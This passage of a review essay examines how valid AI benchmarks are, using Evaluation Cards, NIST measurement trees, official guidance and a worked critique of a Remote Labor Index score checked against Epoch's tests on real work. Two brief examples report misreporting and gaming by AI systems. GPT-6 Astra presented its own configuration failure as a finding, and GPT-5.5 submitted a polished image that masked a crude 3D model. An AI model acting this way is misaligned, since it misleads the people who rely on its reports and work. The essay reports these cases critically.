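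In their view, a science needs testable theories, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that hold outside the test. It also improves its instruments over time. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to build a fixed benchmark quickly and expect it to lose most of its value within months.

### Lessons from cars and medicines

Weidinger and colleagues' first lesson is that evaluations should track what happens in real use. Drug companies test a medicine before release, and doctors and patients then report side effects. An American database of such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a new dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

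The second lesson is to keep revising what one measures. Car-safety campaigns focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects the people inside, and later, in Europe, also on the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. An AI developer might find that generated code passes every test but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer could then add a test of how easy the code is to read. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this changes both the definition of good code and the instrument used to measure it.

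The third lesson is that institutions need funding. A 1966 US law led to an agency that tests vehicles, enforces mandatory standards and has had millions of vehicles and tyres recalled. The agency estimates that car-safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. AI evaluation is becoming too expensive for volunteers. Researchers could run some older language tests on a laptop, but running HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

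These comparisons are a good argument for monitoring AI systems after release, but they make the measurement look easier than it is. Road deaths are a criterion anyone can count, whereas failures of "reasoning" have to be defined before anyone can count them. Better crash tests would also have saved far fewer lives if manufacturers had been free to ignore the results.

Weidinger and colleagues reverse the order of events in one of their historical examples. They credit a 1938 law with creating the US Food and Drug Administration, and say that Harvey Wiley's team worked there when it fed suspect chemicals to a "Poison Squad" of volunteers. Wiley began those experiments in 1902, in a government chemistry bureau, and they helped win support for the food and drug law of 1906. In this case good measurements came before a strong regulator, which is encouraging for AI researchers who don't have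 one.

A standard form is an easier way to change reporting habits. Model Cards are short documents in which developers describe an AI model and are expected to report its results separately for different groups of people. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Model Cards made this kind of reporting more common across machine learning.

### What 52 studies recommend

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, have designed something similar for evaluations. They first reviewed existing advice, selecting 52 of 748 sources, published between 2020 and 2025, and extracting 730 recommendations, warnings and other points. The 52 include *Safetywashing*, two chapters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Weidinger and colleagues' paper, and an early version of Wallach and colleagues' framework.

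About 44% of the items of advice concern reporting and transparency, 21% concern reliability and validity, and only 5% concern monitoring after release. An item could count under more than one heading. If these sources are typical, the field has written much more about how to describe a test than about how to find out whether its results hold in use.

Pairs of reviewers agreed almost perfectly on how to classify the items, with kappas of about .87 to .90 for the main categories. The instructions may have raised agreement, because reviewers were asked to flag a classification that seemed wrong but not one where another choice was also reasonable.

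Reuel and colleagues then sorted the advice into five parts, with the help of seven earlier frameworks, including Bean and colleagues' checklist.

| Part | What evaluators should document | Items closest to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, construct, test items, ethics | A definition of the construct, its link to real use, and known limits on validity |
| Before execution | Scoring, judges, held-out data, pilot runs, contamination | Why the "correct" answers are correct, and how anyone checked the judges |
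| Execution | Logs, changes made during the run, problems | Patterns in the failures, and differences between runs |
| Lifecycle | Access to data, versions, maintenance | When to evaluate again |
| Reporting and publication | Results, comparisons, costs, materials for replication | Evidence for each claim |

The first part covers most of the recommendations in the frameworks from earlier sections. It even includes publishing a plan before anyone builds the test, which would make it harder to adjust a definition to suit the results.

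The sources conflict in places, including over the meaning of "evaluation". In some it means a narrow test of performance, and in others an assessment of risks to society. Reuel and colleagues record such disagreements without trying to settle them. They describe in general terms a tension between thorough methods and feasible ones, and another between standard tests and tests that fit a particular purpose. For example, readers could compare products more easily if every developer used the same bias test, but a hospital and a recruitment firm may need different definitions of bias.

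The researchers are now surveying experts to find out where they agree. The results would be useful, because a team with one week can't tell from a list of everyone's advice which items matter most.

### What a filled-in card contains

Evaluators have rarely kept filling in long forms, so software fills in most of an Evaluation Card from existing material. The card combines a description of the benchmark, which a language model writes from papers and data pages, with records of test runs and basic facts about the model being tested. In June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

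Each card traces a score to its source. For example, a card shows that the 0.994 in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The card also shows whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how many of 28 fields are filled in, who reported the score, and whether other sources agree. Non-specialists can choose a plain summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

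One of the paper's examples is a score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark. Writer, a company that did not develop Kimi K2 Thinking, tested the model and reported 84.3%. The record lists the company, its testing software and the source of the questions, but the printed version omits the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the limit on answer length. This limit can greatly affect a score, as it did when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 41% on the same questions.

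The example also contains the kind of mistake the cards should prevent. The score is for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but the description attached to it is for the full GPQA set, which has 448. A reader could easily compare the 84.3% with the experts' 65% on the full set and draw too strong a conclusion.

### What the cards reveal about developers

Across the whole collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published these settings in documents that the software didn't read, so the figures may understate how much they disclosed. But readers who compare scores in a public table will usually have no more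 information than the database contains.

GPT-5 had 213 results on 118 benchmarks, of which 27 came from OpenAI. Only 11 of the 213 included both temperature and answer length. Three organisations reported its score on MATH-500, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. (The higher figure is from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source of the 0.994, so even one organisation can have two results for what looks like the same test.)

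Such disagreements seem to be common when more than one organisation reports a result. In 181 cases, two or more organisations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than five percentage points. This cut-off is the same whatever the size of the test, and on a 30-question exam a difference of two answers exceeds it. Some differences may also arise because the software matched results to the wrong benchmark. It identified the right one in only 77.4% of a sample that the researchers checked.

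The median benchmark in Reuel and colleagues' database has entries for only 10.7% of the 28 fields (three fields), which mostly reflects how far the researchers had got with the database. They conclude that documentation is thin, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one of the descriptions written by a language model, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a description had entries for 93% of the fields, and the rest had 11%.

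The card also has fewer requirements for validity than the five-part scheme. Under the scheme, evaluators should define the construct and explain how it relates to real use. The closest fields on the card are "overview", "goal", "interpretation" and "limitations". The "validation" field covers quality control and steps to make results reproducible. No field is for reporting whether the scores agree with another measure of the same construct or predict anything outside the benchmark.

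A benchmark can have a nearly complete card and no evidence that it measures what its name suggests. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, has 26 of the 28 fields filled in. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, so the cards carry no grades or pass marks. Adding a field for validity evidence would help more, even if it were empty for most benchmarks.

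### Combining results in a tree

A card places results side by side, but decision-makers often want one number. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce one while showing how it was derived. All five work at or with NIST, the US standards institute. Their "measurement tree" starts with raw data at the bottom, as leaves. Each node above the leaves represents a construct and summarizes the nodes directly below it, using a rule the designers choose. The top node, or root, is the overall result.

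Their simplest example has four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose these are risk ratings for a chatbot, where higher is worse, and the first two are for accuracy and the last two for privacy. Averaging at every step gives (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 for accuracy, (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 for privacy, and 2 at the root. The table compares this with two other choices.

| Groups of ratings | Rule | Values for the two groups | Root |
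|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 2, 2 | Average | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 2 | Maximum | 3 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3, 2, 2 | Average | 1 and 2.33 | 1.67 |

The same four ratings give an overall risk of 1.67, 2 or 3. An ordinary index would involve the same choices, but the tree makes them visible, so readers can object to them. The tree doesn't show which choice is right. Greenberg and colleagues say designers should draw on expert knowledge and validate the constructs with methods like those of Adcock and Collier or Wallach and colleagues.

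They also define a strict way to compare two systems with the same tree. One system ranks below another only if its value is no higher at any point in the tree, from the leaves to the root. A chatbot with a root of 1.5 would not rank below one with a root of 2 if it had a higher, and therefore worse, rating on a single leaf. This makes it hard to win by improving one number, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

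A pilot study used trees to assess three applications. It drew on 19 ordinary users, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions, and scored risk from 0 to 10. One application, a meal planner, scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. The root of its tree took the maximum of the three scores, so its overall risk was 6.30, whereas an average would have given 4.16.

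Taking the maximum is a reasonable way to be cautious, but here it gave the most weight to weak evidence, because the high ratings in the scripted tests came from small samples, which produce extreme values more often. Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the three applications because their trees don't yet include uncertainty. They also list formal validation of the instrument as future work. NIST (2025) has since used the same trees in an official report and says the technique "holds great promise for future AI evaluations".

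The pilot's overall score is labeled "validity and reliability risk", which refers to whether the meal planner does what its users need, and does so consistently. In the frameworks from earlier sections, validity is a property of the measurement. Official documents often use the word in the pilot's sense, as in the standard phrase "test, evaluation, verification and validation", so "validation" in a government text does not by itself mean that anyone has to defend the construct being measured.

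### What official guidance asks for

The US document closest to the frameworks is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says that consistent ways to support validity "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft asks evaluators to state an evaluation's intended use and the capability or construct it assesses.

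That request matters because it leads evaluators to state their claim before choosing a test, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend. But an evaluator could name a construct, such as "mathematical reasoning", without defining it.

A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with what NIST calls the statistical validity of benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and recommends a family of statistical models that can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. NIST tried these methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that they measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. Following this advice gives evaluators better error bars, but it doesn't help them establish whether a score measures reasoning or only performance on exam questions.

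Two other projects are broader. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for an organisation to design its own set of tests and link the data to "measurement concepts of interest". This resembles the step from concept to instrument in Wallach and colleagues' scheme. But the organisation chooses the concepts, so a company could choose those on which its product does well.

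The other project is a proposed standard for testing AI systems. Under NIST's 2025 outline, organisations start with their objectives, turn these into requirements, and then choose suitable methods. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked for a separate subsection on measurement science, covering construct validity, internal consistency and test–retest reliability. NIST expects to pass its drafts to standards organisations, which will probably change them, so the final standard could be stronger or weaker on measurement science.

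Governments have also worked together on common practices. In July 2026 an international network published a guide to automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, and it also excludes red teaming and tests of AI agents. The narrow scope is sensible, since countries can agree more easily on how to run a test than on what its results mean. But validity concerns the interpretation of results, so the guide does not address most of the problems described in earlier sections. A laboratory could follow it carefully and still present accuracy on GPQA as graduate-level reasoning.

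None of these documents creates a legal duty to show that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Buyers could make some of the guidance binding by contract. A hospital, for example, could require a supplier to define any ability it advertises and to provide evidence that the test scores predict results on the hospital's own cases.

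## One result under every framework: what they share and where they differ

A buyer who wants to write such a contract first has to work out which conclusions a supplier's published score supports. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The three main frameworks each lead to a different objection to concluding from this score that AI can now do about two fifths of remote freelance work.

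*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, such as animating an advert or drawing up floor plans. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with a professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is equivalent to 99 successes on 240 projects, compared with 43 for Fable 5.1.

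### What counts as doing the work

The first of Wallach and colleagues' four levels is the background concept, here the automation of remote work. That could mean replacing a freelancer entirely, doing most of the labour while a person checks it, or just making the work cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues count work as automated if the finished files satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. This definition is more explicit than those of many benchmarks.

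The 41.3% is also narrower than "work", because it covers only producing a deliverable from a complete brief. Freelancers ask what the client meant, negotiate and make revisions. The index's briefs were all completed in advance, and the agents were told not to ask questions. The index also excludes jobs that depend on contact with the client, such as tutoring, jobs that need a team, and work that a web-based viewer can't display. That last restriction is practical, but it changes what the number means.

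The rating scale has a gap as well. Its lowest point is for work that satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is so much worse that a client would reject it. The middle point is for work that matches the professional's and that a client would accept. A logo that is slightly worse than the professional's, but that the client would happily pay for, doesn't clearly fit either rating. This hardly mattered when most AI work was plainly bad, but it matters more now because more of the work probably falls near the boundary between the two.

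The reported reliability of the judges also needs updating. Mazeika and colleagues found that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed in that round. Two judges who each approved a random 2.9% of deliverables would agree just as often:

*0.029² + 0.971² ≈ 0.944*

If judges approved 41.3% of the work at random, they would agree about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement on Fable 5.2's work would be impressive. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. Their judges spent 11.4 minutes on average assessing work that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours. Judges can reject a corrupt file after a quick look, but they may need longer to approve a detailed architectural model.

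The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, gives an example in its July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

The same update explains why the index still uses human judges. The makers built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, where people had found 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, where people had found 8.33%. If it recognised every real success, it must have wrongly approved about 12% of the failures. Errors at that rate would turn a true score of 33% into 41%:

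*0.33 + 0.12 × 0.67 ≈ 0.41*

Anthropic describes its methods in the model's system card, where a careful reader would check who judged the 99 successes. An evaluator who followed Wallach and colleagues would also want a second instrument, such as a blind comparison in which people who commission such work say which version they would pay for. The index's own judges know which version is the AI's, because they use the human version as the reference.

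### Two fifths of which projects

In Chouldechova and colleagues' form, the task is to measure the share of acceptable results in Fable 5.2's attempts at projects from the remote freelance market. The discussion above covers the concept, but the other three elements also involve choices.

The amount could be a share of projects or of money. In the original results, an agent called Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each, worth $858 and $1,280. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total. Anthropic's 41.3% is a share of projects, and the share of money could be much lower. The difference may have narrowed, because the Center for AI Safety found in July that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and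 longer projects generally cost more.

Each instance is an attempt by a model together with its tools, time and budget. GPT-5 completed four projects through a command line and two through a graphical interface. The July update gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its work. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas the average attempt in 2025 had cost $2.34. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but those two figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models. Fable 5.2 seems to have had no advantage in effort over the other models in Anthropic's table, since it ran at "high" effort while the others used their highest available setting.

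The population is the most serious problem. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers and kept those that met their criteria, rather than drawing a random sample of jobs. They show that the average project takes about as long as the average job in a sample from Upwork, which is useful but covers only one characteristic. They also compare the mix of work with Upwork's list of categories, but this ignores how many jobs each category contains, and they acknowledge that actual jobs are more skewed toward software.

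These choices don't all bias the score in the same direction. Leaving out jobs with a lot of client contact probably raises it. Leaving out content writing probably lowers it, because AI could already do many of those projects. The makers excluded them for that reason, since including them would reveal little. That is sensible for a test meant to distinguish between models, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much work AI can do.

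An invented example shows how much the missing work could matter. Suppose that the kinds of project in the index make up half of the market, and that AI succeeds on 41.3% of those, 90% of writing projects and 10% of projects that need client contact or a team. If writing is 15% of the market and the last group 35%, the overall rate is

*0.50 × 41.3% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.35 × 10% ≈ 38%*

The rate falls to 30% if writing is 5% of the market and rises to 54% if writing is 35%. The ordinary 95% interval for 99 successes in 240, roughly 35% to 48%, doesn't account for uncertainty about writing's share.

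An evaluator using the template would therefore ask for a list of all jobs clients posted in some period, with their categories and prices, and draw a random sample from it. Upwork presumably has such a list. Without one, evaluators could at least weight the existing results by each category's share of the market, though this would not correct for the missing categories.

Another team, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), deliberately chose an unrepresentative population. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will have the most impact. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design and quantitative trading but leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on their benchmark, ahead of Fable 5.2. That ranking could be right for those areas without being much evidence about the freelance market.

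### Which claims the score supports

Salaudeen and colleagues would first ask what sort of claim the sentence about two fifths of freelance work makes. The table compares that claim with three other claims that someone might base on the same score.

| Claim | Type of claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 99 of these 240 projects | The criterion that the index measures | Checks on the judging |
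| It would match them on about two fifths of similar projects with complete briefs | The same criterion on new cases | Results on fresh projects from the same categories |
| AI can do about two fifths of remote freelance work | A different criterion | Results for the missing kinds of work, weighted by their share of the market |
| AI has the general skills to take over new jobs as they arise | A construct | A definition of those skills, and evidence that several different tests of them agree |

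The second claim is fairly well supported. The makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and the projects are real work, most of which clients paid for. The third claim needs much more evidence. Mazeika and colleagues come close to making the fourth when they suggest that an AI that could automate all current remote work would probably have many of the same general skills as people. Their argument is about a score near 100%, so it gives little support to a similar claim at 41.3%.

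For a practical decision, the most useful evidence would be criterion evidence, which shows whether models with higher scores also do better at real jobs outside the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has provided a little by testing models on its own staff's work.

### Epoch's work as an outside check

In its October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned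 no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Someone choosing between them by that index would have missed a 17-point difference on work Epoch needs done.

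One pair of models can't show that the index is a poor guide in general. It worked well in the October round, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did equally well on Epoch's tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives their index scores as 166 and 164. Lee also shows that models with different strengths can nearly tie, since GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software. The averages on Epoch's tasks are uncertain too. In a set of 11 tasks, scoring 0% instead of 65% on one would lower a model's average by six points.

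Epoch's results agree better with the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on both tests, with 17.9% and 20.8% on the index and 65% each on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 was well ahead on both, with 41.3% and 82%. We would expect this pattern if the index predicted success at real work, but the comparison covers only three models and assumes that Epoch's two rounds were equally hard. GPT-6.2 Astra, which isn't in Anthropic's table, would be a good test, because Epoch's results suggest that it should score well below 41.3% on the index.

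Fable 5.2 can match professionals on 99 freelance projects, yet it completes none of Epoch's tasks to the required standard. The standards differ, since work at Epoch's employee level has to meet every requirement, whereas the index's judges overlook small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. Hong also found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, in analysing a data centre. Both tests also exclude work that AI could already do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The score of zero is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

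### The frameworks side by side

| | Wallach and colleagues | Chouldechova and colleagues | Salaudeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A concept that people understand in different ways | A measurement task with four elements | A claim that someone wants to make |
| Treatment of populations | Outside the four levels | One of the four elements, with its own definition and sampling design | Part of external validity |
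| Role of construct validity | Central, and extends to the definition itself | Confined mostly to the concept column | One of five kinds, and most important when the claim involves a construct |
| Intended user | People who design a measure, and people it affects | Teams that plan or compare evaluations | Anyone who has to rely on an existing score |
| Main cost | Expert time to write and test a definition | Access to a list of real cases, and labels for a sample | Little for sorting claims, but possibly a lot for missing evidence |
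| Main objection to "two fifths of remote freelance work" | "Work" has come to mean delivering files from a complete brief | The projects aren't a sample of the market | The index measured a different criterion |

All three frameworks lead to the same verdict on the claim, but they aren't fully independent, because everyone who wrote the template also worked on the four levels. None of the frameworks includes a rule for when the evidence is good enough.

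The frameworks also overlap more than the table suggests. For example, an evaluator using the four levels would call the missing contact with clients a gap in the definition of work. One using the template would call it a restriction on the population, and one using the claim-centred process would call it a weakness in content or external validity. Their remedies would differ, though. The first would rewrite the definition, the second would sample jobs that involve clients, and the third might tell the company to make a narrower claim. Only the third remedy takes little work, but it adds no evidence about how AI deals with clients.

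The most helpful framework depends on where a measurement is weakest. Measurements of stereotyping are usually weakest in their definition. The Remote Labor Index has a decent definition, and its population is the larger problem, so its makers would probably gain most from the template. For a journalist or policymaker with the score and an hour to spare, the claim is the place to start.

### Do errors multiply?

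Agents such as Fable 5.2 go through longer tests than chatbots that answer exam questions, and each stage of a test can introduce errors. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that these errors compound. Caban considers three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the users whom the agent deals with, and judging the results. Each receives a validity score from 0 to 1, and the overall validity is at most their product:

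*V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃*

If the stages score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the overall validity can't exceed 0.42, even though no single score is very low. Caban proposes not basing important decisions on a benchmark with an overall validity of 0.50 or less without independent validation.

Caban describes the formula as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and it depends on the strong assumption that failures at each stage are independent. If one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, they may share biases, and Caban warns that the true validity could then be lower than the formula gives.

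A more basic problem is that the three scores measure different things. *V₁* measures how much the mix of tasks overlaps with an ideal mix, *V₂* how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V₃* how much judges agree. Their product therefore has no clear meaning. A *V* of 0.42, for example, wouldn't mean that Fable 5.2's true score was 42% of 41.3%.

The product isn't a reliable upper limit either, at least for estimating a success rate. Suppose the ideal test is half coding and half design, but the actual test is all coding, so *V₁* = 0.5. If a model succeeds on 40% of each, the test still gives the correct rate. Errors in a success rate add up, but those in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 30% of the tasks are the wrong ones, simulated users change the outcome of 20% of attempts, and the judge misgrades 25%. The reported rate could be off by as much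 as 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 percentage points if all the errors pushed it the same way, or by nothing if they canceled. Evaluators therefore need to know the direction of each error as well as its size.

Caban couldn't calculate the product for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. Three of the four underlying benchmarks score results by a fixed rule, such as running a program's tests, so there is no agreement between judges to measure. For the fourth, nobody had published a comparison between its automated judge and people. Some of the other inputs are also questionable. The *V₁* of 0.62 for a retail customer service test comes from the airline part of that benchmark, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Caban also acknowledges that the *V₁* figures for the other three benchmarks come from faults that are arguably in the scoring, not the tasks.

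The practical advice holds up better than the formula. A good judge can't make up for a bad set of tasks, so evaluators should check every stage and report what they find. Caban also reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this doesn't show how common the omission is. The 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index isn't corrected for chance either.

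Caban suggests that only the judging stage directly applies to benchmarks with fixed tasks and human judges, which would include the Remote Labor Index. That seems too generous to these benchmarks, because their tasks still had to be chosen. For the claim about two fifths of freelance work, the choice of projects is probably a larger source of error than the judging.
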